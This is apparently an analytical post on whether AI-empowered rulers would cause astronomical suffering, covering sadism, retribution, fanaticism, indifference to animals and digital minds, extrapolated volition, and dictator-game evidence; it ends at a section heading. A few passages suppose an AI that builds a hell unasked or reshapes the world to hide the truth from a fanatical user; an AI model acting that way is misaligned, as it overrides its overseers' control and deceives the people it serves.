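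A third ruler believes that the journalist's lies started a riot in which forty people died, and that he deserves to suffer for it. This preference is retributive, so proof that the journalist was innocent should end it. Aristotle defines anger as an impulse to take revenge for an unjustified slight, and he advises speakers who want to calm an audience to present the offender as having acted involuntarily or as very distressed at what he did. The wish to punish would probably survive even if punishment were useless. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler 2025) cites evidence that people playing economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, and that they fit punishments to the offence more closely than to what would prevent another one. How many people the ruler wants to punish depends on how many he believes are wrongdoers.

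The ruler who enjoys dominating people visits the cell every week to make the journalist beg. He wouldn't need the cold if the journalist begged without it, and his visit would fail if the journalist endured it in silence. Some people dominate others because they fear that anyone who doesn't depend on them will abandon them, as one of Habryka's commenters suggested. Security might cure them, but it wouldn't change someone who has no such fear and simply likes bending people to his will. He may be satisfied with dominating a household or a court, or he may keep looking for people who have not yet submitted.

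Spite can have a pettier cause. Suppose the ruler and the journalist both write poetry, and the public prefers the journalist's. The ruler's self-respect depends on the comparison, so he will keep the journalist miserable even if it means losing a useful propagandist. He might lose interest if the journalist's books went out of fashion. Owning everything would end his envy of other people's wealth, but not of their talent. He has no need to create new victims, but he could still do enormous damage by making sure that nobody in a well-populated galaxy ever writes, thinks or lives better than he does.

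The last ruler is a sadist in the strict sense, because he keeps the journalist cold for the pain it causes. He doesn't care whether his victim is innocent, obedient or obscure, and he would switch to anything he found that hurt more than cold. People who send flashing images to strangers with epilepsy, hoping to cause a seizure, are an everyday example. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* describes an experiment in which people who scored high on sadism were willing to put in extra time and effort for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise. As with Gibbard's Caligula, this cruelty doesn't depend on a mistaken belief that could be corrected, and nothing in the motive limits the number of victims.

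Real torturers often have several of these motives. A ruler may have started jailing critics to stay in office and found that he liked hearing them beg. When he no longer needs to jail anyone to stay in office, he still has that enjoyment as a reason to do it.

### Whether a just punisher is a sadist

Buhler defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering, at least in some context. Someone who wants a murderer to suffer, arranges it, and finds the result fair would count as sadistic even if they took no pleasure in it. The definition excludes behaviour that only looks sadistic. A bullfighting crowd, for example, may enjoy the spectacle and be indifferent to the bull's suffering. Some questionnaires may not measure sadism for the same reason, since agreeing that a fist fight is exciting doesn't show that a person wants either fighter to be hurt.

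In a companion post, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler also separates sadism from spite. He quotes a definition by Nicolas Macé and colleagues, in which a spiteful agent at least sometimes wants to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake. Secretly ruining your life's work would satisfy a spiteful person even if you died believing it a success, but it wouldn't satisfy a sadist, because you never suffered. The two often go together, as in Buhler's example of someone who eats more meat in front of a vegetarian to enjoy how upset the vegetarian gets. He adds that some spite may be worth keeping, since people who will retaliate even at a loss to themselves are harder to bully.

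Buhler's definition of sadism includes people who want suffering only for those they think deserve it, and this is the contested part. He groups them with other sadists because he is concerned with any direct preference for more suffering, even a conditional one, though he grants that psychologists may have good reason to treat them separately.

The same question came up in the comments on the May 2026 reply to Habryka, in which the blogger had used "monster" for people who would go on valuing others' suffering. A commenter asked whether this included anyone who valued justice for its own sake, and thought the label was wrong even for people whose view of justice one rejects. The blogger judged by proportion. Hurting people about as much as they have hurt others seemed completely fair to him, but tempting someone with an apple, then making them and all their descendants suffer for eating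 it, seemed monstrous. He saw a grey area between the two.

To tell the two kinds of people apart, suppose that from tomorrow nobody commits any crimes. Someone who wants only just punishment should be delighted, because he would rather there be no murder than a punished murderer. A sadist who had been using justice as an excuse would be disappointed, and might start inventing offences. Thomas Aquinas drew a similar line in the thirteenth century. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how zealots might misuse advanced AI, quotes his statement that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked". Aquinas explained that the saints rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, not in the punishment as such.

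The essay's survey supports keeping the categories apart. People who wanted someone to create a hell tended to score higher on a sadism questionnaire, but the correlation was only 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. Careless answers may have lowered that figure.

The distinction between punishers and sadists helps predict a ruler's considered wishes, because facts about guilt can change what a punisher wants but not what a sadist wants. However, a punisher may think that half of humanity deserves endless pain without making any factual mistake that evidence could expose. He could then cause as much suffering as the worst sadist, so knowing that he sincerely wants justice tells us little unless we also know whom he thinks guilty and how much pain he thinks they deserve.

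### Bob and the number of victims

The strongest objection Habryka had heard was that some rulers would use their resources to torture their enemies forever. He agreed that this would be very bad. But he answered that a man who hates Bob can keep Bob on Earth and torment him forever, and a man with thousands of enemies can do the same to all of them, without affecting the rest of the universe.

Suppose a ruler torments his 10,000 enemies, and people eventually settle a hundred billion stars, with a billion people living around each. There would be one victim for every ten thousand trillion other people. If everyone lives forever, the proportion never changes. Some readers would still reject this outcome, and how to weigh such torment against so much happiness is a separate question. But for the amount of suffering to approach the amount of happiness, the ruler would have to create new people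 to torment. If he set aside one star in a thousand for this, there would be a hundred million billion victims, or one in every thousand people.

Habryka doubted that hatred of Bob would lead anyone to torture endless copies of him. A copy of Bob is a new person with Bob's memories, and its pain does not add to the original Bob's pain. Torturing copies would hurt the original only if he cared what happened to them, so the torturer would need what Habryka called an "oddly enlightened perspective" on his enemy's values. The torturer would also need an unusual view in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Anyone who adopts a policy of torturing endless copies of a defeated rival has to consider that the rival might have won and had the same policy.

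This argument works well for a ruler whose enemies are specific people he already has, but it is weaker if he hates a category. A man who hates traitors, and counts any critic as a traitor, can acquire new enemies whenever new critics appear. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes one way this could happen. In a purity spiral, members of a movement compete to prove their commitment and keep widening the definition of the enemy. The French Revolution's Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution both had elements of this. A ruler with no rivals has less reason to compete in zeal, so purity spirals are more worrying in a ruling party than in one man, unless the members of his court compete to prove their loyalty to him.

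### Hatred that no amount of suffering satisfies

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, could easily imagine people who would make trillions of copies of Bob. Some would do it as a joke, like people who lock characters from the computer game *The Sims* in a basement because it is funny or, more maliciously, post flashing images on an epilepsy forum. Such a person might torture a trillion copies of Bob because it is the most cartoonishly evil thing anyone could do and there is no reason to do it. A few centuries of reflection ought to be enough for the joker to tire of this, but that would help the copies only if the joker reflected before making them or was willing to stop afterwards.

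The other kind of person really hates Bob, and Sotala thought Habryka had made hatred far too intellectual. Someone obsessed with Bob doesn't consider theories of personal identity. Every thought of Bob makes the hater furious, and the fury creates a need to hurt Bob more, however much Bob is already suffering. Once Bob's pain has reached its maximum, the only thing that feels even slightly like hurting him further is to make another Bob. Each new victim eases the fury a little, but only for a moment before the need returns, so on this account the cruelty isn't limited by how many enemies the hater has.

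Habryka answered that this sounded like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse on reflection. He had described hatred in intellectual terms because he was asking what would remain of it after people thought about it. If most hatred is instinctive, that is a reason to expect it to change a great deal in a person who is safe, rich and out of the loop. He was also not imagining an AI that grants every wish immediately.

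Sotala agreed that some people would recognise the pattern and be glad to lose it, perhaps with something like therapy. Others would experience the hatred as part of who they are. Such a person, he wrote, would realise that letting go of the urge would mean less pain for Bob. Because this person is determined to see Bob suffer as much as possible, they would arrange their reflection so that their hatred could never change.

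Two kinds of hater would respond differently to a pill that ended their fury at once and left them indifferent to Bob. A man who hates Bob as a drinker craves a drink, and is sick of it, may take the pill gratefully. A man who hates Bob for killing his brother, and thinks of his hatred as loyalty, would refuse it as he would refuse a pill that made him forget his brother. Habryka's answer works only for the man who wants relief, although one Bob may be enough to satisfy the other man's loyalty. The most dangerous person would have both a craving that is never satisfied and a conviction that it would be shameful to give it up. This type is narrower than Sotala's description at first suggests, but it is coherent.

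### Power and the feeling of power

Habryka supposed that the ruler in his example enjoys adoration and respect, and pointed out that neither requires the admirers to suffer. Ruthenis replied that enjoying terrorising others is different, because it is a wish to be a tyrant rather than just a dictator, and that many people also enjoy having some group to whom cruelty is acceptable. Their ideal world might include a population kept specifically to suffer. Another commenter knew several people whom scholarship panels had selected for their leadership potential, and who relished crushing others and boasted of being cold-blooded killers in amateur sport.

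One suggestion was that such people really want a feeling. A sadist would probably stop dominating people if it made him feel awful, so perhaps an AI could give him an even stronger version of the feeling he enjoys, without a victim. Habryka didn't accept this because, by the same reasoning, every preference would be a wish for the pleasure of satisfying it, and everyone would end up having their pleasure centres stimulated directly. He expected some people to choose that, but not most.

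The commenter then distinguished preferences that depend on enjoyment from those that don't. People stop watching a film if they aren't enjoying it, but parents go on caring for a child through years when it is often no fun. Lording power over others seemed to the commenter to be the first kind, though they would not bet the fate of the world on it. The distinction is sensible, but it shows only that the tyrant would give up tyranny if it stopped being fun. The tyrant might still refuse a substitute that gave the same pleasure, just as a film lover who would walk out of a dull film may still want a real film rather than an injection that produces the same mood.

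Habryka himself replied to Ruthenis that a wish for people to terrorise is less likely to be scope-sensitive. A ruler might keep some victims around him while a much larger civilisation went on elsewhere. Habryka also thought the ideal mind to terrorise would probably not suffer. On these grounds he was more than 90 per cent confident about the ruler in his title, but less sure how common the traits are in general. He suspected that people who predict a universe full of terrorised subjects are mostly saying whatever sounds evil about an enemy.

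The point about scale is plausible for a tyrant who wants to watch people tremble, since he can watch only so many, but it is weaker for a conqueror. One commenter argued that grandiose people are never satisfied, so a ruler who owned everything within reach might look for other civilisations to threaten. Habryka thought this would be a plain mistake and that a superintelligent adviser would tell the ruler so. The commenter replied that someone who cares less than most people about the worst outcomes, and more about having influence, could rationally take the risk. Better advice makes a man more effective at getting what he wants, but it will not weaken a desire to make everyone submit.

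### Hell as part of a just world

Religious ideas of hell combine retribution with an unlimited sentence. Ruthenis was not sure that a zealot's ideal world would have nobody in it who deserves hell. Habryka replied that nearly everyone with an intact mind would prefer to give up false beliefs that matter for the future, because true ones are so useful. He thought someone would need a very strong commitment to keep believing in hell while knowing everything about the world.

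Ruthenis pointed out that this assumes the zealot wants people in hell because God does. The zealot might by now think that a just world includes a hell, and he could keep that belief after losing his faith. Another commenter went further and argued that a man who gains control of the universe becomes something like a god himself. If he has always thought it right for a god to send people to hell, he can learn that no other god exists and conclude that he should send them there himself.

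Most believers would find that conclusion appalling. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that Christianity and Islam reserve judgement for God, and that no serious theologian has proposed building a hell with technology. But the essay describes several ways someone could persuade himself to build one. People have tried to fulfil prophecies before. ISIS, for example, fought over the Syrian town of Dabiq because a saying attributed to Muhammad made it the site of a final battle. A believer might likewise see making scripture literally true, including its hell, as an act of faith. An AI too eager to please might build a hell without being asked, so that the world matches its user's beliefs.

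Unbelievers can have the same wish. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of capturing Hitler and making every moment feel to him like an infinity in hellfire. Sapolsky's fantasy concerns one man who was guilty of a great deal. Most people likewise want to punish only a fairly small number of serious offenders, and not forever. According to the essay, fanaticism can remove both limits, because the fanatic may think everyone who disagrees with him is guilty and no punishment is long enough.

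When retribution is aimed at a kind of offender rather than at particular people, the number of people to be punished grows with the population. In the essay's survey of six countries, more than half of the respondents said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, and few of these people would act on theirs. But if a ruler sincerely wanted to condemn 1 per cent of people, and ruled a hundred billion stars with a billion people around each, he would want a billion billion people in hell. He could condemn that share of a happy civilisation as it grew, without wanting to create anyone to punish, so the limit in the argument about Bob would not apply to him.

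Whether such a wish would survive depends partly on how much people want the truth. Habryka admitted that his case would be harder to make if many people had a reflectively stable preference for false beliefs, and wondered whether a simple survey could find out if they do. The fanaticism essay reports that about 20 per cent of people in Western societies do not think they should base their beliefs on evidence. It also reports that around 30 per cent of Americans say they would side with their religion if science contradicted it, but this is poor evidence that they would rather be wrong, since they presumably think their religion is true.

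The essay also imagines a theocratic leader who obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040, after having thousands of people tortured and executed. If the AI told him the truth, he would learn that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his interests might spare him this by altering the world to match his beliefs. This is a real danger with an AI that serves a man's present wishes. It is a less direct objection to extrapolated volition, since an AI that shields him from the facts is no longer asking what he would want if he knew them. The essay's better objection is that a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering, much as the second Fred wished to hate Steve more steadily.

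Habryka thought the essay treated fanatics as if they were demons. He argued that very few people cling to an ideology whatever happens, and that a huge proportion of followers mellow or leave when the people around them change. Sotala accepted that many would change their minds in a new setting, but pointed out that an ideology can keep its followers if it keeps their social setting stable. A ruler can choose his own company. If nobody at court dares to disagree with him, he may never meet the conditions in which ordinary fanatics recover, unless he asks his AI to argue with him and listens to it.

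### A considered taste for torture

Someone who simply likes torture is an even harder case for the argument about Bob. One commenter thought Habryka was underestimating how much such people would find in torture. They would see beauty and depth in the many ways of making someone suffer, experiment with new kinds of cruelty, and might even cultivate new forms of goodness in order to corrupt and destroy them. They would also want the people they love to share all this. An art lover who inherited the universe wouldn't be content to preserve Earth's existing paintings, and the commenter saw no reason why a considered taste for torture should grow any less than other tastes.

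Habryka largely agreed. He wrote that an active preference for torture was "much trickier" and that his argument about Bob had concerned hatred of specific people. But he argued that the preference is extremely rare, even among the powerful, and that reports of it usually turn out to be propaganda. He put the chance that the ruler in his title has it at about 3 per cent.

In this reply he shifts from arguing about what cruel people would want to arguing about how many there are. He has some reason to think that safety, knowledge or a limited number of enemies would contain the damage from the other motives. He offers no such reason for a reflective lover of torture, so the case depends on whether his estimate of 3 per cent is right and whether that is small enough.

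The commenter's comparison with art suggests one possible reply for Habryka. Tastes differ in how far they grow. Plenty of art lovers would be happy with one good museum, and a sadist might be satisfied with one dungeon. But Habryka can't rely heavily on this reply, because he needs the ruler's better wishes to keep growing. If a taste for torture stops growing because human tastes generally do, the ruler's love of flourishing may also stop at something as small as a garden.

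### Hollow victims and hollow friends

A ruler might create people to admire him, or countries to conquer. Habryka's other general defence is that a mind designed purely to give admiration, or to be the perfect opponent to humiliate, would probably have little capacity for suffering. On this view, a ruler would have to want victims with full inner lives to cause vast suffering, and few people would want that after reflection. The claim about such minds is open to doubt, separately from the claim about what rulers would want.

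Near the end of the thread, a commenter noticed that Habryka applied this reasoning only to bad outcomes. Habryka doubted that a tyrant would care about the full depth of his victims' suffering, yet he expected the same tyrant to fill the universe with people whose happiness had full depth. If slaves designed for obedience would be hollow, friends and citizens designed for company might be too. The commenter asked why the wish for others to be happy was so different from the wish for them to submit.

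In the thread, Habryka's remark about how widespread the wish for children is comes closest to answering this. A parent wants a real child, just as Alfred wanted a puppy that could feel. A machine that only looked happy would not satisfy anyone who wants things to go well for someone else, because things cannot go well for such a machine.

However, the same is true of some kinds of cruelty. Aristotle observed that people stop being angry with the dead, because the dead can no longer feel the pain that anger aims to cause. He quotes Apollo's complaint in the *Iliad* that Achilles, dragging Hector's body behind his chariot, is venting his fury on "senseless clay". A ruler bent on retribution would feel cheated to learn that the traitor in his dungeon was a puppet that felt nothing, and so would a sadist. Both want victims with inner lives for the same reason that a parent wants a child with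 one, because they care about what the other person experiences.

So the defence protects people from only some motives. A ruler who harms people as a means doesn't need their pain and would be content with machines that served the same purpose. Someone who hates in Aristotle's sense wants his enemies gone and will not create more of them. Someone who wants to be the best poet in the galaxy needs people to surpass, though perhaps any convincing audience would be enough.

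Domination is the hardest kind to classify, and two of Habryka's answers about it are in tension. When a commenter suggested that tyrants want only the feeling of power, Habryka replied that people generally want real things, not the pleasure of having them. If so, a ruler who wants others to fear him should want them to be really afraid, and an actor pretending to be afraid would disappoint him as much as a drug that gave him the feeling of power. Some tyrants might not care whether the fear was real, but then they probably wouldn't care whether their admirers were really happy either.

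The objection therefore weakens Habryka's position in two ways. He can still expect happy people with full inner lives under rulers who love somebody, but he then has to allow for real victims under rulers who want revenge or enjoy pain. And a ruler who wanted other people only as an audience might fill his galaxy with applauding machines that felt nothing, which would leave nobody in torment but only the ruler to enjoy it.

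## People and animals that sympathy does not reach

A ruler can cause widespread suffering without wanting anyone to suffer. He might adore his family, love his country and give little thought to anything else. He might keep cattle in sheds because he likes steak, and evict the foreigners who farm a valley, leaving them with nowhere to go, because he wants to build a palace there. He has nothing against the cattle or the farmers, but their welfare has no weight in his preferences.

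One commenter under *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* feared an indifferent ruler more than a sadistic one. Sadism requires an unusual motive, but a ruler would be indifferent if he simply kept the limited concern most people already have while his AI made him wiser. The commenter hoped that a normal person without rivals, shortages or avoidable ignorance would come to care about more beings, but saw no reason why a psychopath would, since new knowledge doesn't by itself make anyone care.

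Indifference is less dangerous than sadism in one way, because an indifferent ruler causes pain only when something else he wants involves it. Habryka expected that a ruler who didn't care about some class of beings would end up with a world without them, since people don't usually make many copies of things they don't care about.

This is little comfort to people who already exist. Another commenter pointed out that even dictators currently need most of their subjects to be in reasonable shape, but will lose this reason to look after them once AI does the work. The commenter thought the ruler in the title probably cares slightly about his own ethnic group, enough to make its members fantastically rich, but would not say the same of every world leader. People to whom a ruler gave no weight would get nothing from him, however little it took to keep them alive. If his own nation flourished,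 the future could still be much better than an empty universe, but not everyone now alive would find it acceptable.

### The cow that is only muscle and fat

Habryka doubts that indifference would cause suffering on a vast scale. He is answering the worry that a careless ruler would recreate something like factory farming across the cosmos as a by-product of other plans. A farmer who wants beef today has to raise a whole animal, including a brain that evolved to find grass and fear wolves. With ideal technology, the farmer could leave out everything that doesn't contribute to the beef. Habryka imagines muscle and fat cells growing on their own or, more likely, something like a manufacturing plant, with no cow to suffer.

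He then extends the argument from bodies to minds. Suffering probably evolved because it served some purpose, so a mind built from scratch for a different purpose would not inherit the circuitry for it.

The argument about beef is persuasive if the ruler wants only the product and has the ideal process. A partly optimised process might still use animals that feel pain. Breeders have spent decades selecting chickens for more meat, but the birds can still feel pain because the breeders started with an animal and changed it gradually.

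The argument also fails if the ruler wants real animals. The commenter who feared indifference gave the example of a taste for authentic natural environments. A ruler with this taste might cover a thousand planets with savannah and want real lions to chase real gazelles. A gazelle that only acted frightened would spoil it for him. He would leave the real gazelle's terror in place even if he did not enjoy it. Habryka himself holds that people generally want real things and not just the feeling of having them, which makes this taste more plausible.

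In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret suggests other ways wild animals could spread. People might seed other planets with life because they value it for its own sake, or a dirty spacecraft might accidentally carry microbes there, from which animals could eventually evolve. He thinks it plausible that suffering would be very common in these animals' lives and might even predominate, as he believes it does for most wild animals today. This is uncertain because nobody can reliably weigh the good and bad in an animal's life, but the number of animals could be enormous.

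### Minds built for one purpose

The claim about minds depends on the purpose. A program that sorts numbers has no obvious use for pain. But Moret argues that pain was useful in evolution because it steered animals away from damage, and that an AI might find something similar useful for steering its own parts, such as subprograms, robot overseers and robot scientists. A robot that explores an unfamiliar planet has to notice damage, learn from it and give avoiding it priority over other goals. Animals do this by suffering. An engineer might instead use a signal that nobody feels, like the one that makes a thermostat respond to cold, but nobody knows whether this still works when the machine is as flexible as an animal.

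Some purposes may require suffering. Moret mentions simulations of human history, which a future civilisation might run for research. A historian who wanted to know how a medieval town would respond to plague would need simulated townspeople who grieve and panic as real ones did. If the simulation were detailed enough, they might really feel grief and panic. Removing the suffering would then make the simulation less useful, unlike removing the cow's brain, which improves the beef process.

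Digital minds could also suffer in greater numbers than biological people, since, as Moret notes, copying one would probably take few resources. Keeping them in misery could take less effort too. Oppressed human beings try to escape, fight back or stop having children, so keeping a large population of them in misery takes constant work, but digital minds might be unable to do any of these things. Their suffering would also be harder to detect, since an unfamiliar kind of mind may have no face and no way to complain. The ruler would learn of it through an extrapolation procedure that gave him all the facts, but he might never ask about it if he merely gave his AI orders.

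### What a tiny concern can pay for

If the best design for some task turned out to suffer, Habryka relies on his point that even a tiny concern would be enough to avoid it. The commenter objected that this holds only if the harmless method is almost as efficient and the ruler has no other motive for preferring the harmful one.

A ruler who cares slightly about suffering will prevent it only if he gives up very little by doing so. Suppose he can run his factories with subprograms that suffer, or with harmless ones that produce slightly less. If he cared fully about the suffering, he would give up as many as 10,000 units of output to prevent it. But he gives it only one-millionth of that weight, so he will give up at most 0.01 units. He will choose the harmless design if it reduces output by 0.001 units, but not if it reduces output by one unit, even though one unit is trivial beside the harm.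 Doubling the number of factories doubles both the lost output and the suffering, so greater wealth changes his choice only if additional output matters less to him as he gets richer.

The ruler's concern also has to cover the beings that would suffer. When the commenter suggested that a ruler might have no concern for some particular group, Habryka first took this to mean no concern for anyone, and replied that he didn't believe such psychopaths exist. He then corrected himself, saying he thought it quite likely that some people have zero concern for some others, but not that anyone has zero concern for everyone else.

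This concession considerably weakens the argument about resources, because a man's love for his daughter gives him no reason to use any on a chicken, a foreigner or a subprogram. Habryka had also argued that psychopathy, like most things in biology, must come in degrees. Another commenter replied that caring runs from compassion through indifference to pleasure in someone's misfortune, so a spectrum is no reason to expect everyone to be kind.

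### How far people say their concern extends

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) measured how concern falls off with distance. In *Moral expansiveness*, they asked American adults online to place 30 people, animals, plants and places in one of four zones. The inner circle, worth three points, was for those whose welfare the respondent felt personally obliged to protect. The outer circle was worth two. The fringe, worth one, was for those who deserved minimal concern and to whom the respondent owed nothing. Anything for which moral concern would be "extreme or nonsensical" went outside all three and scored zero. The items formed ten groups of three, so each group could score up to nine. The table gives the averages for six of the groups, from the 117 people whose answers the psychologists kept.

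| Group | Average out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Family member, close friend, partner | 8.90 |
| Fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 4.52 |
| Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

A group scores three if a respondent puts all its members on the fringe, which means minimal concern. Chickens, fish and bees averaged slightly below three. Foreigners and opponents scored higher, but got only about half as many points as family and friends.

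Concern for one group was also a poor guide to concern for another. Concern for chickens, fish and bees correlated at 0.26 with concern for foreigners and opponents, and at only 0.08 with concern for criminals. A ruler who cared about animals might therefore give no weight to anyone he regarded as a criminal.

These are small samples of what people say. In a later study, Crimston and colleagues found that each additional point on the 90-point scale was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds of joining a letter-writing campaign for animal rights. The answers are therefore some guide to behaviour, although writing a letter is not much of a sacrifice.

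Better information about pigs would probably help pigs, but it might leave some of people's disregard for them in place, because underestimating animals may be only one cause of that disregard. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, studied speciesism, which means giving individuals different moral worth because of their species alone. They built a six-item questionnaire, with statements such as that humans may use animals however they want, and gave it to 1,108 Americans. The average score was 3.64 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the anti-speciesist side of neutral, and scores varied widely. Across their five studies, they found that people valued some species less even after the analysis accounted for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and capacity to feel.

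Neither questionnaire covered artificial minds. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018), a review of related research, reports that people extend more concern to things that seem to have minds, and especially to things that resemble human beings. This is one reason to worry about artificial minds, because a companion robot with large eyes might win sympathy without feeling anything, while a subprogram suffering in a data centre would get none.

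### What happens when people think about it

Extrapolation would make people think harder, and many philosophers who have thought hard about animals have concluded that species alone shouldn't matter. *Liking but Devaluing Animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found that ordinary people's views moved in a different direction. The researchers told some participants to rely on reason and others on emotion, then asked whom they would help. In one experiment, 508 Americans said how they would divide $100 between two charities.

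Those who relied on emotion gave about $55 to a charity for humans and the rest to one for animals. Those who relied on reason gave the human charity about $73. But when the choice was between dogs and pigs, reason made people more even-handed, and the dogs' share fell from about $74 to $63. The psychologists found the same pattern when people chose which of two beings to save. In a supplementary study, people told to use reason also favoured humans more than did people given no instruction.

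Caviola and Capraro explain this by separating liking from moral status. Participants liked humans and animals about equally, but thought humans mattered much more morally. They liked dogs far more than pigs, but thought the two mattered almost equally. They followed their liking when they relied on emotion, and their beliefs about status when they relied on reason. Thinking therefore made them more consistent with a principle they already held, which ranked humans first.

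The experiments are weak evidence about full reflection. Participants read a few sentences of instructions, and some may have given the answer they thought a rational person would give. Nobody challenged their belief that humans matter more, as an extrapolation that included moral arguments would. But the results count against assuming that more thought always widens concern.

Other findings favour the optimists. Crimston and colleagues report that people are less likely to include animals in their moral circle when they are about to eat meat, and more likely to exclude other people when competing with them for scarce resources. A ruler with unlimited beef made in a factory would have neither motive. There is also some evidence that people help others more when their own basic needs are met.

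The same review reports that people extend moral concern more widely when they decide whom to exclude than when they decide whom to include. They also show more concern for animals after comparing animals with humans than after comparing humans with animals. An extrapolation procedure would have to word the question somehow, and if a ruler's concern for pigs depended on the wording, the ruler would have no settled wish about pigs for the procedure to find.

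### Whether to extrapolate the animals too

Moret proposes a version of CEV in which the AI would extrapolate the volitions of all beings with a real chance of being sentient, including animals and any digital minds that came to exist. Their interests would then count without relying on human concern. If someone created a population of suffering minds, their wish for the suffering to stop would count as soon as they existed.

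Moret defends this by comparing it to a case where an AI company extrapolates the volition of only its chief executive, or only of men. The chief executive might turn out to care about everyone equally, but most people would not want to depend on that. Moret argues that animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV, with worse prospects, because humans already make vast numbers of them suffer terribly for the sake of taste. We would expect less from men's considered wishes if men treated women the way people treat farm animals.

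On Arbital, Yudkowsky answers that if people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated volitions will discover this and protect the animals. If the people who want animals included are wrong that animals matter, including them from the start could make the mistake permanent. He also warns that extrapolated animals might want very strange things, and could outvote humanity to choose a world in which they become god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals. He thinks it fair for people who care about animals to use some of their own influence to protect them, since others may not share their view.

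Yudkowsky concedes that his first two points would equally justify extrapolating only the volitions of the people who built the AI, so his argument has to depend mainly on fairness. Moret replies that CEV includes young children and people who have never heard of AI, even though they, like animals, have no power, and that leaving out animals is unfair for the same reason. He expects prey animals' wish not to suffer to outweigh any wish predators have to hunt them.

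This answers the worry about lions better than the worry about strangeness. A squirrel has no opinions about government, so a procedure that gave it a superhuman education would have to supply nearly everything it then wanted. One of Habryka's commenters made this point about both animals and babies, saying that most of the result would be up to whoever did the extrapolating. But it is much clearer that a squirrel is better off out of pain, and an AI could give weight to that without working out what the squirrel would want if it were educated.

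Yudkowsky's reply is weaker when the extrapolated volition is a single ruler's than when it is humanity's. No minority of animal lovers can restrain the ruler, so if he still has no concern for chickens after reflection, his volition gives them no protection.

Moret has doubts about trying his own proposal. People who want a human-only version might react against it and leave animals worse off. An AI that valued digital minds might also create huge numbers of them and then fail to recognise that some were suffering. This disaster would be less likely if the AI had never cared about digital minds.

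## What experiments and surveys show about generosity and cruelty

The people who argued about rulers in 2026 made very different guesses about how common lasting cruelty is. One commenter thought that around 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy once nobody is pressuring them. Another thought that fewer than 5 per cent would want large-scale suffering after reflection. The blogger who replied to Habryka in May guessed that between 5 and 50 per cent would go on valuing other people's suffering. No experiment can measure what people would want with far more knowledge and thousands of years to think. But economists and psychologists have spent decades watching people share money with strangers, destroy it, and decide whether to hurt something, and their results show where that reflection would start.

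### Sharing money with a stranger

The usual test of generosity is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, decides how much of a sum, often about $10, to pass to a stranger. Andreoni and Miller's token experiment was one version of this game. In *Dictator games* (2011), Christoph Engel combined 616 versions from 129 papers. On average, dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything.

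At face value, this means that nearly two-thirds of people will give up money for a stranger who can do nothing for them, which is more than Hume's "cool preference" required. But how much people gave depended a good deal on the circumstances. Dictators gave more when the recipient seemed to deserve it, and less when they had earned the money themselves. Students gave less than other adults, so experiments on students may make people look less generous than they are.

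The economist John List suspected that the game itself pushes people to give. Someone who is handed money and asked how much to pass on may feel that giving nothing looks mean. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), he gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. In the ordinary version, 71 per cent of dictators gave some away. When he also let dictators take $1 from the other player, only 35 per cent gave anything. When they could take all $5, only 10 per cent gave, and most took something.

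The dictators could still have given as much as before. If they had given $2 because they thought it the best choice, it would be odd for them to start stealing as soon as the rules allowed it. More probably, many dictators in the ordinary version gave because they didn't want to make the meanest choice available. Once the meanest choice was to take the other person's money, they could keep everything they had and still feel fairly decent.

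List found more restraint when both players had worked for their money. About two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, although they could have taken a stranger's money without being caught. This looks more like Sen's commitment than sympathy, since they respected what the stranger had earned but did nothing to add to it. Such a principle would protect people from a ruler only if he believed they owned something.

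Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people want to know if their choices hurt someone else. One player, the dictator, chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and option B, which paid both players $5. Fourteen of 19 dictators chose B. Another group of dictators saw that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but not what the other player would get. There was an even chance that A was the better option for both players. Dictators could click a button to see the other player's payments for free, but 14 of the 32 did not. Among the 16 for whom A would leave the other player with $1, only six chose B.

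These are small groups, but later experiments found much the same. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined results from more than 6,500 people and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. When people could stay ignorant, the share of generous choices was about 16 percentage points lower than when the experimenters told them the effect. People who chose to find out were somewhat more generous than people who were told automatically, which suggests that some of them looked because they wanted to be kind.

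An extrapolation procedure that supplied all the facts would remove the excuse of not knowing. A person's considered wishes might therefore be fairer than their behaviour, at least if they would be ashamed to harm someone knowingly.

Most of these experiments involved less money than a restaurant meal, so people may have been generous because it cost them little. Ryan Dwyer, William Brady and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* A wealthy couple provided $10,000 for each of 200 people in seven countries, who had three months to spend it. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on charity. The researchers told half the recipients to post about their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and both groups were generous.

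This is good evidence that people share large sums as well as small ones. It is weaker evidence of generosity to strangers, because much of the money that benefited others went to friends and family. The participants had also just received a large gift from someone they had never met, which may have put them in a generous mood. A ruler who believes he earned his power is more like the dictator-game players who had earned their money.

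### Paying to destroy someone else's money

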